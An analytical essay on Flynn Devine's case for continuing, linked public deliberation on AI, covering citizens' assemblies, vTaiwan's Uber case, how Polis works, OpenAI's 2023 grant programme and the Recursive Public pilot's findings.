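# Flynn Devine's case for continuing, linked public deliberation on AI

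## Flynn Devine's work and the origins of the Recursive Public project

Flynn Devine is a public deliberation practitioner who worked on citizens' assemblies before turning to artificial intelligence. Devine argues that a one-off consultation on AI soon goes out of date because the technology and people's views of it keep changing. Devine thinks public input should instead come from a continuing series of linked discussions, each informing the next and reaching decision-makers.

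*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest statement of this view. It reports on a pilot funded by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Three organisations ran the pilot: vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic community; Chatham House, a think tank in London; and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation based between the United States and Britain. They used "recursion" to mean feeding the results of deliberations and decisions into later deliberations, across groups and over time. The design draws partly on the citizens' assembly but much more on vTaiwan, and these two models have different ideas of who should be heard.

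### From citizens' assemblies to online deliberation

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lot to reflect a population, who study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Most have 99 to 150 members and last several weekends, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Citizens’ Assemblies* (McKinney, 2024). The organisers plan the event and recruit the members, who learn about the topic from written materials and from experts, campaigners and other speakers. The members then deliberate, and trained facilitators help them listen to one another and offer reasons that people who disagree could accept. They settle their recommendations by consensus or by a vote, and the organisers take the results to a legislature or another body, and to the wider public.

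Organisers use a lottery because an open invitation mostly attracts people who already care about the subject and have the time and confidence to speak in public, while an election attracts people willing to campaign. A random draw gives everyone on the list the same chance of an invitation. Many people decline, however, and those who accept are not typical, so organisers also stratify the selection. They sort the people who accept by characteristics such as age, education and region, and sometimes by attitude to the issue, then draw the final members so that the group's make-up matches the population's. They hope that such a group, given time and good information, will reach roughly the conclusions that the whole population would reach under the same conditions. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues, however, that an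 emphasis on deliberation and selection by lot has led scholars of AI and democracy to the wrong questions.

Devine was a founding team member of the Global Assembly, which in 2021 brought together 100 people from around the world to deliberate on the climate and ecological crisis. In their later funding proposal to OpenAI, vTaiwan and Chatham House called it the first citizens' assembly at global scale and said that over 100 organisations in more than 50 countries had collaborated on it. The assembly presented a "People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth" to COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. One member, Mulki Devi, a farmer from the Indian state of Bihar, spoke on the conference's first day. Devi, as quoted in the Global Assembly's own report (2022), described crops rotting in the fields and farmers dying, and asked that those who suffer most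 from climate change have a place in the decisions.

Running an assembly across that many languages was hard. McKinney recounts that speakers had to pause for translators, who could not get through all the learning materials, and that members who spoke English had easier access to information than the rest. Devine was among the practitioners who commented on a draft of the independent *Global Assembly Evaluation Report*, and so would have known about these difficulties. In *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Mellier and Wilson (2023) argued for continuing the assembly after Glasgow as a permanent body, so that citizens could take part in long-term decisions. Their proposal resembles Devine's later argument, though a permanent assembly could still work through its questions one at a time, without carrying anything over from one to the next.

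By mid-2023 Devine's work had changed direction. The proposal to OpenAI describes Devine's specialty as citizens' assemblies, "with a recent shift to online deliberation and participation". It doesn't explain the shift, but one possible reason is that the Global Assembly had 100 seats for a world of some eight billion people.

### vTaiwan and the Uber case

vTaiwan combines online and face-to-face deliberation to inform law. It came out of the Sunflower protests of 2014, when students occupied Taiwan's legislature over a trade agreement with China. Afterwards the government invited activists to create a platform through which it could communicate better with young people, and g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of civic-minded programmers, built one. MIT Technology Review dates the platform to 2015; vTaiwan's members count from 2014.

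Its best-known case concerned Uber, which entered Taiwan in 2013 and met immediate opposition from taxi drivers and taxi companies. According to FPRI's *Uber’s Taiwan Trauma* (2017), the company responded that it was not a taxi company. Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped run the discussion and later became Taiwan's digital minister, has said that the organisers first surveyed the parties to establish the facts. They then gathered people's feelings online and took the results into face-to-face meetings, with a livestream and a text channel for people not in the room. Cabinet members made the decision, and Tang says the three earlier stages informed it.

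The online stage ran for four weeks in the summer of 2015. About 3,000 people took part, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, and they agreed on a handful of points that helped set the agenda for a public meeting on 27 August. In an interview on archive.tw (2016), Tang said the first of the points later ratified was that private cars dispatched through a digital platform should be legal and should not have to be painted yellow like taxis.

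The Uber case is decent evidence that a large and heated public discussion can produce specific points for a cabinet to act on, but it does little to show that the discussion settled the dispute. Uber suspended its service in Taiwan on 10 February 2017, saying that it hoped to reset its conversation with the government. People still often tell the case as a success story. The case page of the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind the software that vTaiwan used, links to an article called "How Taiwan solved the Uber problem".

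The Uber case also shows the basis of vTaiwan's claim to legitimacy. In the pilot report, Devine and colleagues call it a "voices in the room" approach, meaning that a discussion has standing if every group with a stake is present. For Uber, those groups were Uber drivers, taxi drivers, riders and policymakers. Tang also remembered people who drove for neither side but wanted to think the question through. Participants don't need to be typical of the population. A vTaiwan discussion without taxi drivers would have failed, even though a citizens' assembly without them could still be a fair sample of Taiwan. The drawback is that the organiser has to decide which groups have a stake, whereas a lottery takes at least part of that choice out of the organiser's hands.

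vTaiwan never held the power to decide. It depended on a government that wanted to listen, and that link has weakened. By 2025, as People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes, the community ran entirely on volunteers, without direct government support. It had five to seven active contributors and drew about 50 participants to an event. Its coordinator, Peter Jia-Wei Cui, who is also one of the seven authors of the pilot report, said that some of its feedback had found its way into the National Human Rights Commission's recommendations on Taiwan's draft AI law. Cui also said that the group has no figures for how many policies its work has directly shaped.

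### How Polis works

The software in the Uber case was Polis, an online tool that lets participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and that groups participants by how they voted. The Recursive Public pilot also used Polis.

The organisers first write seed statements, which cover a range of views and give the first participants something to react to. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time, and anyone can add a new statement for others to vote on. Because participants write much of the questionnaire as they answer it, Devine and colleagues describe the tool as a "wiki-survey" that gives participants some say in which questions people will discuss. Participants cannot reply to each other directly. Moderators remove duplicates and statements that are abusive or off topic.

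The software then looks for people who vote alike. The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement can count as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. A table with hundreds of columns is impossible to picture, so the software first compresses it. One method, principal component analysis, finds the few directions along which people's votes differ most and gives each person a position on them. A second method, k-means clustering, then divides people into a small number of groups. It places a centre for each group, assigns every person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. The procedure uses only the votes, not the wording of the statements, so people who vote alike can land in the same group even if their reasons differ.

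The grouping matters because a simple vote count doesn't show who agrees with whom. Suppose 100 people fall into a group of 70 and a group of 30. All 70 and none of the 30 agree with one statement, while 49 of the 70 and 21 of the 30 agree with another. Both statements have 70 per cent support overall, but only the second has 70 per cent support within each group. Polis reports show this difference, and vTaiwan takes the statements that divide the groups to a meeting where people can explain their views.

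The tool is not neutral. *Sorting a Public*, a study of the Uber discussion, traced how users, moderators and the algorithm formed and re-formed the issue over time. The organisers still choose the seed statements and decide what to remove.

### OpenAI's grant programme

The chance to apply this work to AI came on 25 May 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit arm announced ten grants of $100,000 in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). The grants were for teams that would test democratic ways of choosing the rules for AI behaviour, within the limits of the law. Each team had to build a prototype, involve at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October and release its code under an open-source licence. Applicants had just over four weeks to apply.

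OpenAI limited the programme to questions about how its models should behave, such as whether an assistant may give medical advice or how it should talk about public figures. It did so partly because it could test the answers on modified models. Teams could pick a question from a list or write their own. The results would not bind the company, "at least for now", and OpenAI wrote that the specific answers mattered less than improvements in the process.

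According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 applications arrived from 113 countries. A committee of employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten teams, aiming for a range of backgrounds and approaches. vTaiwan and Chatham House were among them. They had chosen a question from the list about whether an AI system should change its answers on subjects such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights depending on the country or culture where it is used.

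The plan from vTaiwan and Chatham House fit poorly with one part of OpenAI's call, which defined a democratic process as one in which a "broadly representative group" deliberates and decides. The two organisations proposed to recruit from their own networks because, they said, newcomers often lack the skills to take part well in so short a time. They offered to try a different sample if OpenAI preferred. Their proposal returned to the "voices in the room" idea, this time with a practical justification. The plan also included two "snapshots", reports of agreement, disagreement and new issues at one moment in a continuing deliberation. The first was due on 6 October and the second on 24 November, which left seven weeks for the first to inform the second but put the second after OpenAI's deadline.

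### Two meanings of "recursive"

The project's name comes from "recursive publics", a term the anthropologist Christopher Kelty used in a 2008 book on free software. Kelty was interested in programmers who argue about software and also create it, along with the licences, servers and mailing lists they use to argue. These publics are recursive because they maintain and alter the means of their own existence. The proposal to OpenAI opens with Kelty's description of them as able to address existing power "through the production of actually existing alternatives". vTaiwan fits that description well because its founders were programmers who disliked how their government consulted people and built an alternative.

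A few paragraphs later, the proposal uses the word in a different sense. The "Recursive Public process" is a deliberation whose outputs go back in as inputs, so what recurs is the content of the discussion. Either kind of recursion can exist without the other. A company could run a chain of linked consultations on closed software that no participant may touch, which would be recursive in the project's sense but would not create a recursive public in Kelty's. A free-software community could control every tool it uses and never hold two connected deliberations. By November, the pilot report no longer cited Kelty and used "recursion" only for the flow of information between deliberations, communities and decision-makers. The change matters because Kelty's publics can build the alternative themselves, while participants in a chain of consultations have only as much power as someone else agrees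 to give them.

### Devine's later work and the written record

Devine has since moved among organisations that work on the same problem. OpenAI listed Devine as an independent researcher in 2023. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) gives Devine's next recorded affiliation as Boundary Object Studio, about which little is public. The paper sets out the Democracy Levels, a scale of how much decision-making power an authority has passed to democratic processes. In April 2026 the AI & Democracy Foundation, a Californian nonprofit that promotes citizens' assemblies and similar bodies for decisions about AI, listed Devine on its team page without a job title. Its chief executive, Aviv Ovadya, is the paper's first author and advised the OpenAI grant teams in 2023.

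Very little of the writing is Devine's alone. The proposal is a joint text. The pilot report lists Devine first of seven authors, and the Democracy Levels paper lists Devine sixth of fourteen; neither attributes particular arguments to particular authors. Devine was one of six listed speakers from the project at OpenAI's demonstration day for the grant teams in September 2023, but the published transcript, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), does not identify who made each of the team's remarks. Shu-Yang Lin, a co-author, spoke about the project's lessons at a civic-technology conference in June 2024, according to the programme entry, mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024). Devine also published an essay on Substack in 2023, which is probably the piece that McKinney cites in passing as a sign that practitioners had become interested in using AI in citizens' assemblies.

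The clearest record of Devine speaking alone is Maria Luciano's account of a webinar on AI and democracy, which she attended and wrote about in November 2023. *Collective intelligence and AI governance* (Luciano, 2023) quotes Devine opening the talk with a call for "participatory practices in AI that can move at the same pace as technology" and social norms, and that adapt so that their outputs keep their "relevance and power". Devine then explained recursion under four headings that match those in the pilot report almost word for word. The match doesn't establish who drafted the headings, but it does show that Devine presented that part of the report in person.

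The only text from 2025 or 2026 with Devine's name on it appears to be the Democracy Levels paper, which the International Conference on Machine Learning published in 2025. It is therefore unknown whether Devine would now change anything in the 2023 argument.

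## Why Devine wants deliberation to be continuous and connected

Devine's argument starts with an objection to how organisers usually consult the public. In the pilot report, Devine and colleagues call existing methods "monolithic" because organisers take one issue to one group of people, over one period, and get one output, usually advice for a government decision. The team thinks this suits AI badly because passing a law is a single event, while AI governance has to keep changing as new capabilities and uses raise questions that nobody could have put to the group at the time.

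Devine and colleagues say that existing approaches "tend to be" monolithic, which allows for exceptions. Some citizens' assemblies are permanent, and Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the research institute DemocracyNext, had a central role in designing the first of them.

They never set out their reasoning formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. AI, its effects and people's views of it keep changing.
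2. A consultation with a fixed question, group and closing date captures only what those people thought about that question at that time.
3. Public input makes a decision legitimate only while the input still fits the question and the public's views.
4. Legitimate governance of AI therefore needs public input that continues, with each round taking up the results of earlier ones.

A decision is legitimate, in this sense, if the people who live under it have good reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. Devine and colleagues write that legitimacy "most likely" requires an ongoing process, and they were right to hedge. Their argument depends most on the third premise, which they don't defend. Most democracies reject it for elections, where a government keeps its mandate for four or five years whatever its polling. A defender could answer that voters get another chance at the next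 election, while people consulted only once do not. That is a fair reply, but it supports regular repetition more than constant input.

A regulator could keep the advice it receives on AI reasonably current by convening a new assembly every two years. But unless the assemblies were connected, each would begin without knowing which disagreements earlier members had narrowed or what the regulator had done with their advice. The case for connecting them depends on how much later assemblies gain from earlier work.

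### Recursion and the other requirements

The pilot report breaks recursion into four features. One is "dynamic issue surfacing", which lets participants raise and rank new problems as they appear, so the list of questions stays current. Another is "time-fluid conversations", in which organisers feed old conclusions into new discussions where people can revise them.

"Process chains" connect many deliberations so that very large numbers of people can contribute without all joining the same one. According to OpenAI's transcript of its demonstration day, a member of the team described the aim as infrastructure for comparing and connecting processes with different audiences. The fourth feature, "multiple audiences and outputs", means fitting the results to the people who will use them, such as policy suggestions for a legislator or technical guidance for an engineer.

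Devine and colleagues also say that process chains keep the collective output representative, which is harder to accept. A perfectly random sample of 150 people has a margin of error of about eight percentage points on an evenly divided question. Pooling ten samples of that size that answered the same question would reduce it to about 2.5 points. But the groups in a process chain mostly answer different questions, so their results can't be pooled. Extra rounds also don't help if the same sorts of people decline every time. Single assemblies have this problem too. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto name small samples and low acceptance rates among four reasons to doubt that assemblies represent the population, and argue that stratifying the selection doesn't solve the problem.

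Recursion is one of four requirements in the report. Another is that many kinds of people take part, including representative samples, officials, developers, civil society, volunteers, minorities, and the communities AI affects most. A group chosen by lot and a group of volunteers could therefore work in the same chain. The team doesn't say how much weight each group should have if they disagree.

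The report also lists public agenda setting and "scalable technology" as requirements. The technology is mainly AI that summarises one discussion so that the next can use it. Devine had already written about the subject before the pilot report came out, in a 2023 Substack essay called "How AI could scale citizens' assemblies". The team hopes to eventually have "automated recursion", in which software would spot a new issue and immediately suggest questions for a narrower deliberation. This would save time, but it would also give the software and whoever configured it some control over the agenda.

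DemocracyNext warns in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* that too much automation could also remove the "productive friction" that makes deliberation valuable. It argues that people build the capacities democracy needs by doing the work together. There is only a little evidence on how participants feel about this. The Philippine news organisation Rappler, another of OpenAI's grantees, ran discussions with both human and AI moderators, and participants found the human-moderated ones more engaging, meaningful and trustworthy.

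### Snapshots, and one cycle from start to finish

Earlier vTaiwan deliberations ended with a formal moment of consensus. For AI, vTaiwan and Chatham House proposed to drop the fixed end date, which would leave decision-makers without an obvious result to act on. The snapshot gives them one by recording agreement, disagreement, new issues and "bridging statements", which people from otherwise opposed groups support. The organisers publish it, send it to decision-makers and return it to the participants, who can refine or change their position.

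The date of a snapshot can affect its result, and someone who wanted a particular result could wait for a favourable week, so organisers should fix the dates in advance. Comparing two snapshots is also tricky. If support for a rule falls from 60 to 50 per cent, people may have changed their minds, or different people may have turned up. To tell which, the organisers would have to ask some of the same people the same question again.

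To see how a full cycle might run, suppose a company sells an AI companion, a chatbot that people talk to as they would to a friend. In January it opens an online agenda exercise to users, parents, therapists and its own engineers. Almost everyone wants a clear reminder that the companion is a machine, but they disagree about the messages it sends to people who have stopped using it. A snapshot records both results.

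The organisers take the disagreement about when, if ever, a companion may contact a user first to a deep dive, the pilot's name for a follow-up deliberation on one narrow, contested question. In March, 60 people read the snapshot, hear from a psychologist and some former users, and discuss the question. They agree that the companion should never claim to be lonely and should never make first contact with anyone under 18, but they remain divided about adults. The organisers send the second snapshot to the engineers as draft rules, to the regulator as a note on child safety, and to everyone who took part in January as a plain summary. In April the company bans first contact with minors, allows adults one message a month and publishes its reasons.

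By November the companion can make voice calls, which the April rule doesn't cover. A review group, including some people from March, receives both snapshots, the company's decision and a record of complaints. It learns that some adults who live alone would like a daily call, while others find one message a month too many. The group recommends that adults choose for themselves and that the ban for minors be extended to calls. It also sends a new issue, companions that imitate a dead relative's voice, to the next agenda exercise.

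A one-off consultation would have stopped in April. An unconnected consultation in November might have found the same gap, but its members would have had to argue about minors again without knowing why the company had chosen that limit. The company could still have ignored either consultation.

### Who chooses the question

Suppose the company had skipped the January exercise and asked people how friendly a first message should be. People could have answered carefully and sincerely even if they would rather the company sent no message at all. For this reason, Devine and colleagues treat agenda setting, deciding which questions people will discuss, as a power in its own right.

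Devine's team points out that different groups rank the problems of AI differently. Technical experts may put the safety of the most advanced models first, defence officials may worry more about hostile groups getting hold of the models, and civil society organisations may want immediate action on facial recognition. These rankings are illustrations that the team did not measure. Any of these groups could run a fair assembly on its own priority and still produce recommendations that leave out what the others care about. The team therefore wants participants to rank the problems too, and wants decision-makers to see where the rankings conflict.

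In the November 2023 webinar, Devine presented a finding from the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology. The project had worked with OpenAI to find out which risks and harms from language models the US public wanted to measure and reduce. As Luciano recounts it, people mostly cared about building good governance into the process, and less about analysing any specific risk. If that is right, a consultation that only asked people to rank a list of risks would have missed the main thing they wanted to say.

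The finding has other possible explanations. "Good governance" is easy to endorse, and people may choose it when they don't know enough to compare particular risks. Luciano connects the finding to a lack of trust in how private companies govern AI, and notes that this distrust tends to steer conversation away from concrete harms. An open agenda could therefore produce many sound principles but little that an engineer could use, so the model also needs deep dives.

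Opening the agenda also gives power to whoever takes part. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that citizens' assemblies and similar processes take a lot of time, so groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate. An online agenda exercise is less demanding, but an organised group could still flood it with statements and votes. Someone also has to turn many priorities into a question people can answer, and so keeps some of the power the exercise was meant to share.

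### Whether public input goes out of date

OpenAI's January 2024 review of its ten grants gives the best direct support for the first premise. Many teams found that public views changed frequently, "even day-to-day", and OpenAI concluded that this could affect how often to collect them. The review gives no figures for the changes and doesn't say whether the teams asked the same people twice.

Changes in people's answers from one day to the next are an odd reason to consult them more often. AI had hardly changed overnight. Some participants may have learned something, and others may never have had a settled view, since people often answer an unfamiliar question differently the second time without having changed their minds. More frequent polling would mostly record that variation. People with unsettled views need time, information and someone to argue with, all of which a long assembly offers.

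A clause from the sessions of another grantee, the Collective Dialogues team, more clearly supports revision. It called for regular additions and updates to whatever policy the group adopted, to keep up with new issues, better understanding and AI's growing capabilities. On average, 85 per cent of participants supported it. However, the clause doesn't specify who should make the updates, so someone could vote for it and be content to leave them to a panel of experts.

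OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to capture values that are hard to change, and sensitive or frequent enough to detect real shifts in opinion. This suggests that different questions need deliberation at different speeds. People's views on whether an AI companion may exploit loneliness probably change slowly, so a long, infrequent deliberation could settle the principle. How the principle applies to voice calls became a question only when the companion could make them.

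*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that because there may be no time to deliberate in an emergency, an assembly could meet beforehand and set limits within which officials may act quickly. An assembly might do the same for ordinary decisions about AI. So the evidence supports reopening a question when the facts behind it change much more than it supports keeping every question open all the time.

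### Rival designs

The kind of process Devine calls "monolithic" can work very well. In the French Citizens' Assembly on End of Life, 184 people chosen by lot deliberated for 27 days over four months and heard from more than 60 experts. According to RSA's *Assembly required* (2023), they reached 92 per cent consensus on 67 recommendations, which they delivered to President Emmanuel Macron on 3 April 2023. The members knew the question, when they would finish and who would receive their answer. Few people could give 27 days to a process with no end. A government also finds it harder to overlook one large, public set of recommendations than the latest in a stream of updates.

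A single assembly is a serious alternative for questions that change little over time. Whether the law should allow assisted dying will be much the same question in five years. But a four-month assembly on a particular AI product, after several months of preparation, could easily report on a version that the company had already replaced. A single assembly therefore seems better suited to questions about lasting limits than to detailed rules for a product.

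Other designs fall between a single assembly and a continuous process. Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, an options paper for the campaign group Connected by Data, drew on interviews and workshops from mid-2024 to set out five:

- a citizens' review of scientific reports and summits on AI
- a global citizens' assembly that runs independently
- separate dialogues held in many parts of the world
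- a collective intelligence process that relies on technology
- AI topics placed within deliberations that already exist

The technology-based process is the closest to the Recursive Public model. The citizens' review may be the more interesting alternative, because it could get continuity from events governments already hold. Citizens could meet before each summit, respond to the latest scientific report and check what had happened to their previous advice. That would keep much of the benefit of recursion, and each round would have a firm deadline and decision-makers present. But the summit's organisers would choose most of the agenda. Adding AI topics to existing deliberations would probably be the cheapest option, but each host would have its own timetable and its own reasons for consulting the public.

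Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han raise a more basic objection in *AI and Democratic Publics*. They argue that democracy depends on lasting groups whose members share interests and negotiate with one another over many years, and that parties, movements and associations do this better than a gathering convened to discuss a question. One of their examples is the dispute over the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donor families. Over a decade, repeated contact helped them reach a compromise that most of them could accept.

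Their other main example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith coalition in Minnesota. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members and some of its rural members supported the ruling. The coalition held together and helped pass a large package of social legislation the following year. Farrell and Han credit years of regular meetings where leaders from each group had practised settling their differences.

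They explicitly reject the idea of a public as a momentary snapshot of opinion, and their criticism points to a weakness in the Recursive Public model. A process chain carries information from one round to the next, but the people may change every time. A new participant can learn from a summary what others agreed, but won't get allies from it, or a reason to keep pressing a company that ignored the agreement.

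Devine's team has a partial answer. It planned for "long-term community engagement", preferred to recruit from existing communities, and urged OpenAI to stay in touch with participants. Farrell and Han themselves think that longer-term assemblies would plausibly do better than short ones, because their members would develop lasting common interests. Organised groups also see only part of the whole, as the essay concedes, and people who use an AI companion alone at home may not belong to any group that could speak for them. A process chain could bring such people in, but it would work better if some of them stayed from one round to the next.

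### Fatigue, cost and lack of finality

Continuous deliberation is demanding for participants. vTaiwan and Chatham House acknowledged in their proposal that the recursive process might strain participants' capacity, that an international one would be hard to coordinate, and that people might see less reason to join without a government-mandated outcome. They planned to brief participants properly, use online tools available at any hour, and hold each online session twice for different time zones. These measures would help with a single round. Over several years, it helps more that nobody has to attend everything. One person can vote online for ten minutes while another spends a weekend on a deep dive. Organisers could also pay participants, an incentive the pilot report mentions.

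According to OpenAI, two grant teams found that participants in a deliberation session on AI policy became more likely to think the public could help guide AI's behaviour. They might not still think so after many sessions that produced no results.

The proposal to OpenAI put about 80 per cent of the $100,000 grant towards the technology and facilitation team, 15 per cent towards events and publication, and only 5 per cent towards digital infrastructure. The usual reply to concerns about cost is that AI will make deliberation cheaper, but cheaper software would barely reduce that budget unless it also replaced some of the staff's work. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, writes that AI makes structured, high-quality dialogue possible among tens of thousands of people, where organisers could once manage only dozens. But officials have to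 read the results and respond to them, and Weinberg argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation on this scale. A chain with a few well-run rounds may be more useful than a huge one that nobody has time to answer.

Lack of finality is the hardest of the three objections to answer. People who lose an argument can try to reopen it in the next round, and a company can't build a product around a rule that might change every month. Snapshots help a little by giving everyone a dated result, but they don't decide anything. The obvious remedy is to let each decision stand for a set period and reopen it early only for a stated reason, such as a major new capability or fresh evidence of harm. Devine and colleagues propose no such rule, so a company that adopted their model could put off an unwelcome change by pointing to the next round.

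## What the 2023 pilot tested and found

The 2023 pilot tested parts of this model with about a thousand people. Devine and colleagues ran two kinds of online deliberation on Polis, an agenda exercise and a deep dive. According to mySociety, participants in the agenda exercise proposed and voted on what should be "top of the agenda" as humanity develops AI. In the deep dive, participants considered what principles should guide AI where human rights intersect with local law and culture, and whether AI's answers should change from place to place.

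### Who took part

An international cohort of 528 people did the agenda exercise. An international youth cohort of 327 and a Taiwanese cohort of 212 did the deep dive. The team recruited all of them openly, with no budget for it. It publicised the project on social media and in newsletters, including those of Effective Altruism London and the Democracy Network. It found the young people through a youth network at Chatham House, and in Taiwan it used existing networks and contacted key stakeholders directly. The cohorts total 1,067, although the pilot report elsewhere gives the number of online participants as "700+". Without the youth cohort, the total is 740, which would fit the smaller figure, but the team doesn't explain the difference.

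The international cohort came from 52 countries, but 52 per cent of its members were from the UK. About 65 per cent were men, 52 per cent worked in or around AI, and 21 per cent came from academia or education. The turnout shows that a small team could attract about 250 people from outside the AI field to a discussion of AI policy without paying for recruitment. The team also took it as evidence that "a significant proportion" of the general public wants to take part in AI governance, but it can't show that, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it.

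Supporters of citizens' assemblies would object to the pilot's whole method because the volunteers were not a representative sample, so its percentages describe only those volunteers. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy and development, describes deliberative polls on AI chatbots that used national samples in four countries and recorded opinion before and after people deliberated. Polls like these can estimate what a country's people would think once they had heard the arguments.

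Devine's team replies that it wants unrepresentative groups because they let small groups of experts and minority communities contribute what they know. It also thinks any group should be free to form a cohort. This is a good defence of the agenda exercise as a way to collect ideas, since volunteers' ideas can be as good as anyone else's. The defence is weaker once the team counts votes and reports the results as public consensus.

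The deep dive also did poorly by the team's own "voices in the room" standard. LGBTQ people in countries that punish them probably have the most at stake in whether AI changes its answers on LGBTQ rights. The team doesn't break down the youth or Taiwanese cohorts by gender, sexuality or country, so readers can't tell whether any such people took part.

### What participants agreed on

The team said a statement had "firm consensus" if at least 70 per cent agreed with it, and called it "super-consensual" at 90 per cent.

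| Exercise | Participants | Statements | 70% or more agreed | 90% or more agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International cohort, agenda | 528 | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
| Taiwanese cohort, deep dive | 212 | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |
| Youth cohort, deep dive | 327 | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |

Many of the popular agenda statements were broad. Participants agreed by 83 votes to 4 that global regulation should involve civil society, academia, industry and the open-source community, and by 75 to 6 that laws and regulation should ensure transparency in how people use AI. Almost anyone could accept these statements without knowing what they would have to do differently. Participants were more specific about international institutions: they rejected a world government and a global AI agency but wanted a permanent global forum on AI regulation.

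The table makes the youth cohort look more divided than it was. Of those who took a side, 79 per cent rejected the statement that ChatGPT should have different answers on women's rights in different countries (207 votes to 55), and 72 per cent rejected the idea that it should follow a country's laws even where the country does not respect human rights (195 to 74). On a third statement, 74 per cent agreed that AI should not make decisions in situations with an ethical dilemma (102 to 36). All three results exceed the 70 per cent threshold, so the table's count of two must either leave out rejections or include "pass" votes in the total.

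A smaller majority, 144 to 106, thought AI tools should reflect religious traditions in very religious countries. Together, the votes suggest a position OpenAI could have used, that an assistant may adapt to local tradition except where that would weaken people's rights. However, different people may have made up each majority, and the team reports no vote on the combined position.

In Taiwan, about 40 people met in person to build on the online results. Most agreed that users should be able to switch the kind of output they get, but they argued over whether AI models should localise their answers at all. Most also agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an output is biased or discriminatory, but they disagreed about who should have the final say. Disagreements like these are more useful to a company than another statement that everyone supports, because they show which decisions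 it still has to make.

### Whether agreement fades as questions narrow

Devine and colleagues concluded that significant public consensus exists on broad questions about AI but "may break down" on narrower decisions. They said this matched other work, citing a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to help write principles for an AI model. The drop from 79 per cent of statements to 4 per cent seems to support their conclusion.

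Taiwan's cohort also did the deep dive, yet 57 per cent of its statements reached firm consensus. The two deep-dive cohorts differ by 53 percentage points, more than twice the gap between Taiwan and the agenda exercise. So who took part, or exactly what the team asked them, seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the question was broad or narrow.

The two cohorts may have answered slightly different questions. The mySociety listing presents the two halves of the deep-dive question as separate consultations, one on whether AI should follow specific principles and one on whether its responses should vary by culture and region. The team describes the Taiwanese exercise as about principles and the youth exercise as about variation. People usually find it easier to agree on a principle than on when to make an exception to it.

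Polis also affects how much agreement appears. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that 81.7 per cent of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. High agreement is therefore normal on Polis, and the youth cohort's result is the unusual one. Gelauff also found that 29.4 per cent of votes on organisers' opening statements were disagreements, compared with 17.0 per cent of votes on participants' own statements. Organisers typically write about 23 opening statements. If Devine's team did the same, these would have made up 6 per cent of the statements in the agenda exercise but 45 per cent in the youth one. That could explain only a little of the difference in agreement.

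Another complication is that from 2018 to early 2025, Polis was more likely to show people statements that others had agreed with. The formula that set a statement's priority included its smoothed rate of agreement, (A + 1)/(S + 2), where A is the number of agreements and S is the number of responses. After ten responses, a statement that everyone agreed with had a rate of 11/12, and one that everyone disagreed with had a rate of 1/12. The software squared the formula's result, so the first statement got 121 times the priority of the second if they were otherwise alike.

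This matters more in a long exercise, where people see only some of the statements. The six popular agenda statements whose votes the team published each received between 46 and 87 agree or disagree votes from a cohort of 528. Two of the youth statements received more than 260 from a cohort of 327. Gelauff says people who see mostly agreeable statements may feel pressed to write agreeable ones, but the data don't yet show whether this happens.

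The strongest evidence for the team's conclusion is the number of statements that passed 90 per cent agreement. Nearly half the agenda statements did, compared with only two in Taiwan and none in the youth cohort. But the team doesn't give a minimum number of votes for these counts, and near-unanimity is easier to reach when few people have voted. With five votes, a single dissenter lowers agreement from 100 to 80 per cent.

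The deep dive was also about one of the most contested subjects in the world, so the pilot can't separate the effect of a narrow question from the effect of a controversial one. A narrow question about whether a chatbot must admit to being a machine might have produced near-complete agreement. A fair test would give the same people a broad statement and then several specific versions of it, on both controversial and uncontroversial subjects. The team's conclusion is plausible, but the pilot is weak evidence for it.

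### How Talk to the City mapped the agenda

The agenda exercise gave the team hundreds of statements to make sense of. Polis, which groups people who vote alike, wasn't much help because the votes didn't divide people into very distinct groups. The team then turned to Talk to the City, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute that groups ideas with similar meanings.

A language model extracts the main arguments from what people wrote. The tool then turns each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This places "AI uses too much electricity" close to "data centres waste energy", even though they share almost no words. Clustering software groups nearby arguments into topics, and a language model writes a label and summary for each. The result is a two-dimensional map with similar ideas close together.

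Before making the map, the team reduced 389 statements to 250 by keeping only those with more than five votes and more than 75 per cent consensus. The filter counted consensus in either direction, so a proposal that nearly everyone rejected could stay in. An analyst then interpreted nine clusters by hand, including digital rights, AI and power, and geopolitics. The team acknowledged that other analysts might legitimately have interpreted them differently.

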